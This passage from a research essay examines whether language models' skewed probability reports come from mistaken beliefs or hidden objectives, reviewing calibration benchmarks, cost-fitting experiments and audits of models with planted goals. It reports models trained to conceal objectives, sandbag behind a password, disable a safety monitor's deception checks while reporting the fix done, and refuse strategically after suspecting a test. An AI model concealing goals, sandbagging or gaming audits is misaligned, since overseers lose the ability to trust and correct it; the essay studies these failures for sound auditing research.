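An economist with records like these would probably try the flexible-loss test, which estimates the asymmetry from the errors. Published work on the test, such as *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, still seems to deal with people and institutions. Language models can quickly produce the thousand or so forecasts the test may need. But the test also assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are sound, and more forecasts would not make that assumption any safer.

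### What OptimismBench measures

*OptimismBench* avoids the need for outcomes by asking about the same scenario twice. In one of its 60 scenarios, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model gives the probability that the student passes and, separately, the probability that the student does not. The benchmark then computes

Skew = stated chance of success + stated chance of failure − 100

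A model that gives a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure has a Skew of +15. The benchmark counts this as optimism because a 45% chance of failure implies only a 55% chance of success. Of the 16 models, 14 had positive scores, up to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative scores.

The same two answers also support the opposite reading, that the model overestimated failure, because it put failure at 45% when a 70% chance of success implies 30%. The formula treats success and failure alike, so swapping the two labels in every scenario would leave every score unchanged. Skew therefore shows whether a model's answers add up to more or less than 100%, but not which outcome the model favours.

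A model can be optimistic in both of its answers and still have a Skew of zero. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of passing, and the model answers 90% for passing and 10% for failing. Its Skew is zero whether it believes the 90% or believes 70% and has a hidden asymmetric objective that favors reporting 90%.

Cho and Koshiyama, who designed the benchmark, also give the average answer to each kind of question for six of the models. Averaging a model's stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by its answer about failure better indicates which outcome it favours.

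| Model | Stated success | Stated failure | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

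Most of the differences disappear. By Skew, Haiku and Gemini Pro count as optimistic and Sonnet is the most pessimistic of the 16 models, yet Haiku and Gemini Pro rate success as slightly less likely than Sonnet does. Cho and Koshiyama themselves attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". These scenarios have no known right answers, so the averages don't show whether any model is too hopeful.

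Skew may still measure a real tendency to overrate whatever event the question names. That tendency would also push forecasts towards yes, as in Spiro's results. An asymmetric penalty could cause it. If a model believes that success and failure are equally likely, but its loss makes it best to multiply the odds of the named event by 1.3, it will answer about 56.5% whether the question names success or failure, and have a Skew of +13. A belief error could also cause the tendency, if naming an event makes the model think of reasons why it would happen.

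Comparing base models with their post-trained versions leaves the same ambiguity. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered Skew in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. Only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable. In Gemma-2-2b, Skew rose from −17.5 to +36.0, which means that the post-trained model's stated probabilities of success and failure added up to 136%. Post-training clearly changed the reports, but these are changes in coherence, and they could have come from a change in the model's beliefs or in what it gained by reporting.

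A better test would keep the paired questions but use events whose outcomes later become known. Averaging the two answers would cancel any tendency to overrate the named event. The observer could then check whether the averages were too high for welcome outcomes and too low for unwelcome ones. That pattern would establish optimism, but the observer would still need a way to tell whether it came from beliefs or penalties.

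### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Researchers first tried to separate beliefs from preferences by asking models about each in turn. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models from 2023 and 2024. Newer and larger models did better on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models responded more like people, including in the ways people depart from standard theory. These results don't explain why a model leans one way in a particular decision, because a single decision uses beliefs and preferences together.

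In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. As with flood warnings, the expected loss is (1 − p) × F for diagnosing and p × M for ruling out, where p is the stated probability, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed case. Deferring has a fixed loss, D.

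Yamin and colleagues assume that a model is more likely to make choices with lower expected loss, and that the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its expected loss. Suppose the loss is 5 for a false diagnosis (F), 15 for a missed disease (M) and 2 for deferring (D), and the model states a 20% chance of disease. The expected losses are then 4 for diagnosing the disease, 3 for ruling it out and 2 for deferring, so the model would diagnose about 9% of the time, rule out 24% of the time and defer 67% of the time. The analyst estimates the losses by finding the values that make the model's actual choices most likely. Only ratios such as M/F have a clear meaning, because doubling all the losses has the same effect as making the choices less random.

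The experiments used four medical tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used clinician-specified statistical models of fever and crying in children. The four language models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning. The table shows how often a model's decision matched the choice with the lowest expected loss, given a probability and a set of losses.

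| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted after supplying its own probability | Fitted after supplying the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

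The weights the models stated for missed cases and false alarms matched their decisions poorly. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less often than the one-third expected from choosing at random among three options. Asking about the weights patient by patient helped little, with match rates between 28% and 60%. All the models' stated weights exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, compared with the weights that fit their decisions.

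The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. A high score also means very little in some tasks, where the models deferred almost every time, because any sufficiently low cost of deferring would fit those decisions. If a model never chooses between diagnosing and ruling out, its decisions provide no information about M/F, just as Laidlaw and Russell's clear-cut cases provide none about a threshold.

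### Why supplying a probability changed the apparent costs

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, a prompt that changes only one of them should have a predictable effect. Yamin and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the models either which costs to use or the true probability of disease. They predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of the models' decisions and compared the prediction with the actual reduction.

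| Information in the prompt | Correlation if only that component changes | Correlation with costs refitted to the new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| True probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

When models were told which costs to use, their fitted costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but they often stopped short or overshot, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, and DeepSeek R1 went the wrong way most often. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capable models changed their emergency triage recommendations when the stated costs of missed emergencies and unnecessary escalation changed.

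The 0.56 is a real prediction. The correlation of 0.91 uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose benefit it predicts, so it mainly shows that three numbers can summarize those decisions well.

Supplying the true probability should have helped most where the model's own probability was least accurate, but the improvement was slightly negatively correlated with the model's error. The models also deferred less when the prompt contained a probability, so the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to that of a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own answer from a separate conversation, which should have given it no new information.

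In the example above, a model that always chooses the option with the lowest expected cost will defer when its probability is between about 13% and 60%. Suppose that adding a number to the prompt makes the model defer only between about 23% and 30%. For a patient at 20%, its answer changes from "defer" to "no disease". Because the analyst has held the belief fixed at 20%, the fit can attribute this change only to the costs, and the fitted cost of deferring, D, rises from 2 to 3.5.

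Yamin and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the model's effective preferences, but the wording of their question could also explain the result. They tested whether a model would defer by asking whether it could make a decision about the patient. A model might treat that as a question about whether the evidence is sufficient, which a probability in the prompt would help settle. Alternatively, the model may not have used probabilities until the prompt mentioned one. In that case, the costs fitted to its original decisions were never its costs, because the fit paired those decisions with a probability it had not used.

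### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The cost estimates assume that a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on. Inflated odds would hide the model's true cost ratio, as they did for the flood offices. If a model treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but triples the odds when asked for a probability, its cost ratio will appear to be 3.

Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their estimates were to errors in the stated probabilities:

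- Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the cost ratios by 1% to 2.5%.
- Using the average of five answers in place of one changed the ratios by less than 2%.
- Including the costs in the question about probability gave broadly similar ratios, except for Llama. Its ratio of missed-case to false-alarm costs typically changed by about 0.6.

None of these checks moves every report in the same direction. Random noise largely averages out over many patients, but tripling the odds in every report divides the inferred cost ratio by three. The checks therefore protect well against careless reporting but hardly at all against a hidden asymmetric objective.

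Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had already tested the link between reports and decisions on the same four tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If a model gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of disease, and that number reflects everything it uses to judge who is ill, its decisions should add no information about which of them have the disease. But if 30% of the patients it diagnoses in that group have the disease, compared with 15% of those it clears, its decisions contain information that the reported probability left out.

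The stated probabilities failed this test in all 16 combinations of model and task. The failure was largest for Llama, where knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting disease by about 15%, compared with 5% to 6% for the other models. Recalibrating the probabilities against outcomes did not remove the failure, so miscalibration alone can't be the cause. Yamin and colleagues interpret the extra information in the decisions as belief, but they acknowledge that no observation could distinguish it from a preference that varies with the patient. A model that gives more weight to avoiding missed heart disease in older patients would fail in the same way.

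A model could also pass the test while misreporting every probability. If it tripled the odds for every patient, the patients would stay in the same order and no information would be lost, so its decisions would add no information to the distorted reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that their conditions are the most an observer can test without assumptions about the model's costs, and they note that passing would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

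In another check, they told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. This resembles the announcement of equal penalties proposed in the first section. The stated probabilities of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did when the original question was repeated, while Llama's changed considerably more. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, either no unequal penalty was shaping the stated probabilities, or one was and the announcement didn't override it.

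Stating the costs provides a stronger check. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict all 16 responses. For the most capable models, the hidden number predicted the responses well, and a single stated probability had more than 90% of the hidden number's predictive power. This agrees with *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which found that models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

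Twelve of the 16 responses were decisions under stated terms, which Smolin and Wilder described as a probability threshold, as the penalties for two errors or as a bet. For example, the model might be told that a missed case is penalized nine times as heavily as a false alarm, which makes 10% the right threshold. A model that acted on this threshold but tripled the odds in its reports would start to act at a stated probability of 25%. An observer can therefore compare the stated probability at which a model starts to act with the threshold it should have used. The two were close for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plot. Weaker models missed by more, and often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to take the same risk when it was worded differently.

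So GPT-5.6 Terra's reports largely agree with its actions, at least in these settings, but a hidden objective could still affect both. Suppose a model triples the odds in its reports and also treats missed cases as three times worse than the prompt specifies. If the prompt sets the cost ratio at 9, the model uses 27 and acts once the odds it believes reach 1 to 27. At that point it reports odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, which is the threshold the prompt implies, so it appears to be reporting honestly and following instructions. Comparing its reports with outcomes would show that they were too high, but a model that believed the inflated odds would produce the same reports and actions.

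### Changing the stakes while the evidence stays the same

Higher stakes can also change the probabilities a model states. In the cost-fitting experiments, repeated answers to the standard probability question typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points, while answers to the version that included costs differed from the standard ones by 11 to 22 points. Some of the stated probabilities therefore changed with the costs, even though costs have no bearing on whether a patient is ill.

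Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small open models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They turned records from 20 public datasets into 200 short descriptions of cases, such as a student who might drop out or a transaction that might be fraudulent. For each description, they asked the model for a probability five times without mentioning any decision, and used the average as its reference belief. They then presented the same description with a decision to make, and asked the model for a probability and an action together.

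They used five pairs of costs:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed event | Probability at which acting becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% |

Each pair appeared in eight framings, including insurance, betting, trading and a direct statement of relative costs. The prompts never gave the threshold itself. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting a model.

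The design separates two failures that can lead to the same wrong action. Suppose a model's reference belief is that a student has a 20% chance of dropping out. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support whenever the chance is above 9.1%. If the model now states 5% and withholds support, its stated belief has shifted and its action follows from the new one. If it still states 20% but withholds support, its action contradicts its stated belief.

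Yamin and colleagues measured shifting beliefs as the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability given with the decision. Some difference arises by chance, because the models answer slightly differently each time. The researchers estimated this chance difference by repeating prompts, and removed it by subtracting squares. For example, an average difference of 0.20 with a chance level of 0.08 leaves an excess of √(0.20² − 0.08²), or about 0.18.

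Before training, the models failed in both ways. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response, and larger models did hardly better. The excess shift in belief was 0.16 to 0.24. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions to 5–8% for the three best reasoners, but beliefs still shifted by 0.10 or more across all six models.

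Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples that repeated its reference belief and gave the best action for that belief. They trained some versions to answer directly and others to write out the calculation.

| | Before fine-tuning, direct answers | After fine-tuning, direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excess shift in belief | 0.16–0.24 | 0.02–0.12 |
| Actions that contradict the stated belief | About 25–50% | Lower for every model, but still 16–43% on unfamiliar types of framing |

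Training on written-out calculations worked better for actions. Three of the models then contradicted themselves on fewer than 2% of decisions in familiar framings. But on unfamiliar types of framing, three models did worse than they had when reasoning step by step without fine-tuning, so they had partly learned the framings rather than the rule.

The two failures also responded differently to new material. After training on direct answers, a new framing led to many more wrong actions but hardly affected the stability of beliefs. A new subject doubled or tripled the shift in beliefs but had little effect on actions. If one fault caused both failures, new framings and new subjects would probably affect them similarly. These results therefore give some reason to treat the failures as separate problems in these models.

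The measure of shifting beliefs ignores the direction of the shift, which matters for explaining why a model's outputs lean one way. If stated probabilities rise when the penalty for missed events increases and fall when the penalty for false alarms does, the model is adjusting its probabilities to the penalties, as the cautious forecaster did with point forecasts. If they move up and down with no such pattern, the penalties are only disrupting the answer. Comparing the average stated probability when misses are penalized ten times as heavily as false alarms with the average when the penalties are reversed would distinguish these cases, since the evidence is identical.

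Yamin and colleagues also tested models on prompts that left out one or both error costs. Before fine-tuning, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%, and the trained models declined to choose when a cost was missing. Declining is better for users, but it removes some evidence about how the model weighs the two errors. A model that chooses without knowing the costs has to weigh them somehow, and its choices could reveal its default weights.

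Fine-tuning of this kind can't correct a bias that was present from the start. If a hidden objective inflates every probability, it also inflates the reference belief, so the measured shift is zero. The training then teaches the model to keep reporting the inflated probability and to act on it. An observer who later varied the stakes would find stable probabilities and actions consistent with them, as they would with a model that had misjudged the evidence.

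## Evidence from training incentives, planted objectives and model internals

A hidden objective that inflates a model's stated probabilities and its actions together can pass every behavioural test in the previous section. But developers also know what they rewarded during training and can read a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. To test how much this access helps, researchers have planted objectives in models and asked auditors to find them.

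### When grading rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that the usual way of grading models rewards such answers, though the answers look like overconfidence.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that gives a date a 1 in 365 chance still does best to name it. Now deduct c points for a wrong answer. Answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only when

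p > c/(1 + c)

Setting c to t/(1 − t) makes the threshold exactly t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%.)

Grading answers only as right or wrong is an extreme case of asymmetric loss. A model that withholds a right answer misses out on a point, while a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. An observer who treats every answer as a claim to knowledge will conclude that the model is overconfident, even though its beliefs may be well calibrated.

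Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. This is evidence about tests, and applying it to training assumes that developers tune their models to do well on them. The paper supports its argument with proofs, not a training experiment. It also reprints OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the argument, although reinforcement learning changes much else about a model.

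Guessing can also begin in pretraining, before any answers are graded, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. A model that lacks information about which date is right can spread its probability sensibly over all of them and still name one, because people usually give a specific date when they write about birthdays. In that case, neither a false belief nor a lopsided reward causes the false statement.

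DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when the question was repeated, whereas a model with a firm false belief should give the same wrong date each time. This suggests that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing, but it doesn't show whether it learned to guess from grading or from imitation.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each test question. If the stated penalty is 9 points per mistake, a model with sound beliefs should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%, and at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. If fewer are right, the model may be overestimating its chances or ignoring the penalty, and the observer again faces the problem described in the previous section.

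### Scoring confidence during training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer a question and state its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The squared terms are the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so for any given answer the model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. But the model also chooses the answer, and a proper scoring rule can still reward it for choosing a wrong one. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the Brier score were the whole reward, giving that answer with 60% confidence would lose 0.24 points on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing. The extra point for a right answer removes this incentive, because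 the best answer now earns 0.36 points on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns zero. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the incentive would return, since the best answer would earn about −0.07 points on average.

Damani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, which gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and often removed a paragraph the model needed. Below, calibration error means the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

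| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA is 37%, the same as its share of wrong answers. It would get the same figure if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing on average, but it did not reward these confidence claims, because the researchers asked for a confidence only when they tested the model. The base model was already badly overconfident, and the training reward did nothing to correct that.

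Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other questions, it cut the error by more than half compared with ordinary training, to 0.21. Because nothing in the reward favours overstating confidence, the remaining error is more naturally explained by a failure to generalise to unfamiliar questions than by a learned preference for sounding sure.

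However, the improvement doesn't show why the original model was poorly calibrated. It may already have had good estimates but no incentive to state them, or training may have taught it to make them. Asking the original model to reason about its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so if it had good estimates, a simple prompt did not elicit them.

### Why a known reward leaves the objective open

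A developer's records show which outputs training reinforced on the training examples. Many objectives can favor the same outputs on those examples but different outputs on other inputs. The cat and dog classifiers, on which heavy class weights eventually had almost no effect, were a simple case, and language models provide stranger ones.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses in place of human raters during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to responses with needless decimal places, film recommendations and other odd features. The researchers then trained the model to favour responses that exploited 47 of these biases, leaving out the other five.

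When the developers trained the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, it also exploited the five biases that this stage had never rewarded. It generalized worse when they trained it only to imitate high-scoring responses. Both methods rewarded the same habits, so knowing those habits alone would not have been enough to tell which model would seek high scores in general and which had mostly learned the specific habits.

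### Finding a planted objective

The Llama model is a copy of one that Marks and colleagues built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It is directly relevant to telling a mistake from an objective, because each of its odd habits could come from either. A model might recommend films because it wrongly predicts that readers want them, or because it has learned that recommendations raise its score.

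Before the researchers trained the copy to hide its objective, it answered users who asked about its habits by attributing them to biases in reward models that did not reflect what people actually prefer. If it could say this and still recommend films, a mistaken belief about readers is a poor explanation for the recommendations. However, the training documents describe the same biases, so the copy may have been repeating what it had read rather than reporting the cause of its behavior. After concealment training, it answered the same question by saying that it found its way of expressing probabilities helpful. Its confession rate fell to near zero, even when the AI questioning it already knew its objective.

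Four human teams investigated the original model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had planted, and three found the hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a 2025 rerun with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations, and a search engine for the training data were key to finding the objective, and outside observers seldom have either. Anthropic cautions that the results may be inflated because it developed the agents on this same test.

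Sheshadri and colleagues also found a clue in the copy's activations, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. One feature was active when the model added decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about reward-model biases. Unrelated false beliefs about what readers like would be less likely to share a feature. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the answer.

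### From one planted objective to fourteen

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They implanted each behaviour using example conversations for some models and documents describing it for others, and used two kinds of concealment training. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

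With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool, which had a second AI write many text fragments for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used the model's internals helped with the easier targets, but slightly lowered the success rate on average for models with the stronger concealment training. One of these tools shifted the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often confessed to faults they did not have. A confession obtained this way is therefore weak evidence of a hidden objective.

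Contextual Optimism is the behaviour closest to a skewed prediction. The target model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the target, and no internal tool helped. It succeeded by having the target write the user's next message instead of its own. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare the feedback the target gave people at different companies. On the models with the weaker concealment training, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with one way of implanting the behaviour and 14 of 16 with the other.

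The comparison is much like changing the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. But the author's employer is itself a kind of evidence, so the comparison would not rule out a sincere belief that Anthropic's researchers do better work. An auditor could test for that by submitting the same Anthropic work twice, once as its author and once as an outside reviewer. The praise should be equal both times if it reflects a belief about quality, but not if it reflects a wish to please the author.

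*AuditBench* did not require the investigator to explain the behaviours it found. One planted behaviour was inventing citations about AI safety, which a model might do to deceive, because grading had taught it to guess, or because it believed the citations were real. An investigator that reported the invented citations would be scored as correct in all three cases. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, an investigator was also never penalised for suspecting a model that had none.

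### Audits with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. A low score raises much the same question as a skewed forecast, because the model may be unable to do better or may be holding back. One team built five models from Llama 3.3 70B. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits, such as piling up double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

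The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Probes that look for signs of deception in the activations correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the double negatives.

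In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. This test is based on the idea that one example can release an existing ability but can hardly create a new one. However, this training sometimes improved the benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

The same idea could apply to skewed probabilities. If training on a few examples with a proper scoring rule removed a skew, the model probably already had sound estimates. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which is enough to teach a model new estimates, so their experiment doesn't test this. Taylor and colleagues' false alarms also suggest that an observer would need to know how much the same examples improve a model that is merely mistaken.

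An audit by Anthropic was more successful. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor with two hours to read them identified all five models correctly, while the agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs.

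The other two saboteurs could not be distinguished from the benign models by their average misbehaviour scores, since the benign models were somewhat erratic themselves. They could be distinguished by reading individual transcripts, some of which contained clear sabotage or a stated intent to commit it. The saboteur that the agent had caught was more blatant. Asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, it disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported the problem fixed. When the researchers graded responses for subtle flaws, they found some in every model, including the benign ones. The benign models had none when the researchers counted only outright statements of intent and actions that no mistake could explain.

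That distinction is hard to apply to forecasts. An auditor can recognize a deleted safety check as something no honest engineer would do, but stating a probability of 40% when the evidence supports 20% is an ordinary mistake. A lean in a model's forecasts resembles the averages that failed in this audit more than the transcripts that worked.

None of these audits included a model that was merely miscalibrated. Taylor and colleagues' benign models came closest, but the rules barred them from losing more than five percentage points of accuracy, so they were eccentric rather than misinformed. A direct test would compare models that have learned false base rates with models that have learned to misreport true ones, matched to give the same forecasts. Even if an audit could tell the two groups apart, the result might not carry over to other models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points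 out that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, and that it is unclear whether tools that find them would also find behaviours that arise naturally.

### Probabilities decoded from activations

If a model believes one thing and states another, its activations might give it away. The usual way to look is with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) it is

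decoded probability = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the network and σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the result predicts, as well as possible, whether the model's answer is right.

Probes often find information that stated confidence leaves out. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A standard measure of a confidence score is the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Stated confidence was close to 0.5, while probes on the same questions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

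Damani and colleagues' results let us compare several measures on one model. The first four rows below describe the model after ordinary training, when its outputs expressed certainty about nearly everything.

| Source of the confidence score | Separation on HotpotQA | Separation on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.72 | 0.52 |
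| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence after training with the Brier score | 0.69 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the probe barely separated right answers from wrong ones, while the probabilities the model gave to its own words separated them better than any other measure. On maths problems, the probe did better and the word probabilities were nearly useless. An observer who finds no gap with one internal measure therefore can't conclude that no gap exists.

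A gap between the probe's output and the model's stated confidence does not by itself show that the model is misreporting its beliefs, because the researchers fit the probe to the outcomes. Suppose a model's answers to some hard questions are right 10% of the time, and it says it is 50% sure of them. It may believe 10% and inflate the report, or it may sincerely believe 50% because it overestimates the odds ninefold on every question. Even if the sincere model's activations encoded the inflated odds exactly, fitting the probe would set the constant b to cancel the inflation. The probe would then output 10% for both models, and both would show the same gap.

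A probe trained this way produces the observer's own forecast, made from the model's activations. It can show that those activations contain information missing from the model's report, but not that the model acts on the decoded number. To address this, the observer could fit the probe on topics where the model has no apparent reason to misreport and its beliefs seem sound, then apply it unchanged to the suspicious topic. If the decoded and stated probabilities agreed on the original topics but differed on the suspicious one, a hidden objective would become more likely. The observer would have to assume that the model encodes its beliefs the same way in both cases.

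*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fit one probe to predict the actual accuracy of the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B and a second to predict its stated confidence. The first explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence, but they used perpendicular directions in the space of activations. So the model seems to compute its stated confidence largely separately from whatever tracks its accuracy. The separation may be less complete if the activations themselves are correlated, because perpendicular directions can then still carry related information. A reward for sounding sure is an unlikely cause of the gap, since the base model had not been through the later training that rewards particular answers.

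Other work traces where a model's stated confidence comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted both kinds of probe at every layer of a model for 3,000 trivia questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarizes 2026 research that found models compute a confidence while producing an answer, store it nearby and retrieve it when asked. The paper also describes circuits that raise the stated confidence of wrong answers. Such a circuit would show how a report becomes inflated, but training could have produced it either by rewarding confident answers or by failing to correct an error.

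A more useful check is whether the hidden information affects what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied when Gemma 3 27B declines to answer multiple-choice questions. If the model used hidden information about which of its answers were right, that information should help predict when it declined, even after controlling for its confidence. With that control, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention with a score of 0.51, about the same as chance. This is weak evidence against hidden knowledge influencing the model's decisions, because the activations did not predict correctness well in the first place (0.59).

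### Models that suspect a test

Most of these methods rely on a model behaving the same way when tested as it does elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model that can recognize artificial test scenarios might behave well during an audit and sabotage work afterwards.

One of their saboteurs reasoned this way in a scenario where an employee ordered it to release another AI without authorization and quoted an override code. In its private reasoning, the model referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, wondered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might earn trust it could use later. It then looked up the code, found that it didn't exist, and refused, so its actions alone made it look as if it had followed the rules for good reasons.

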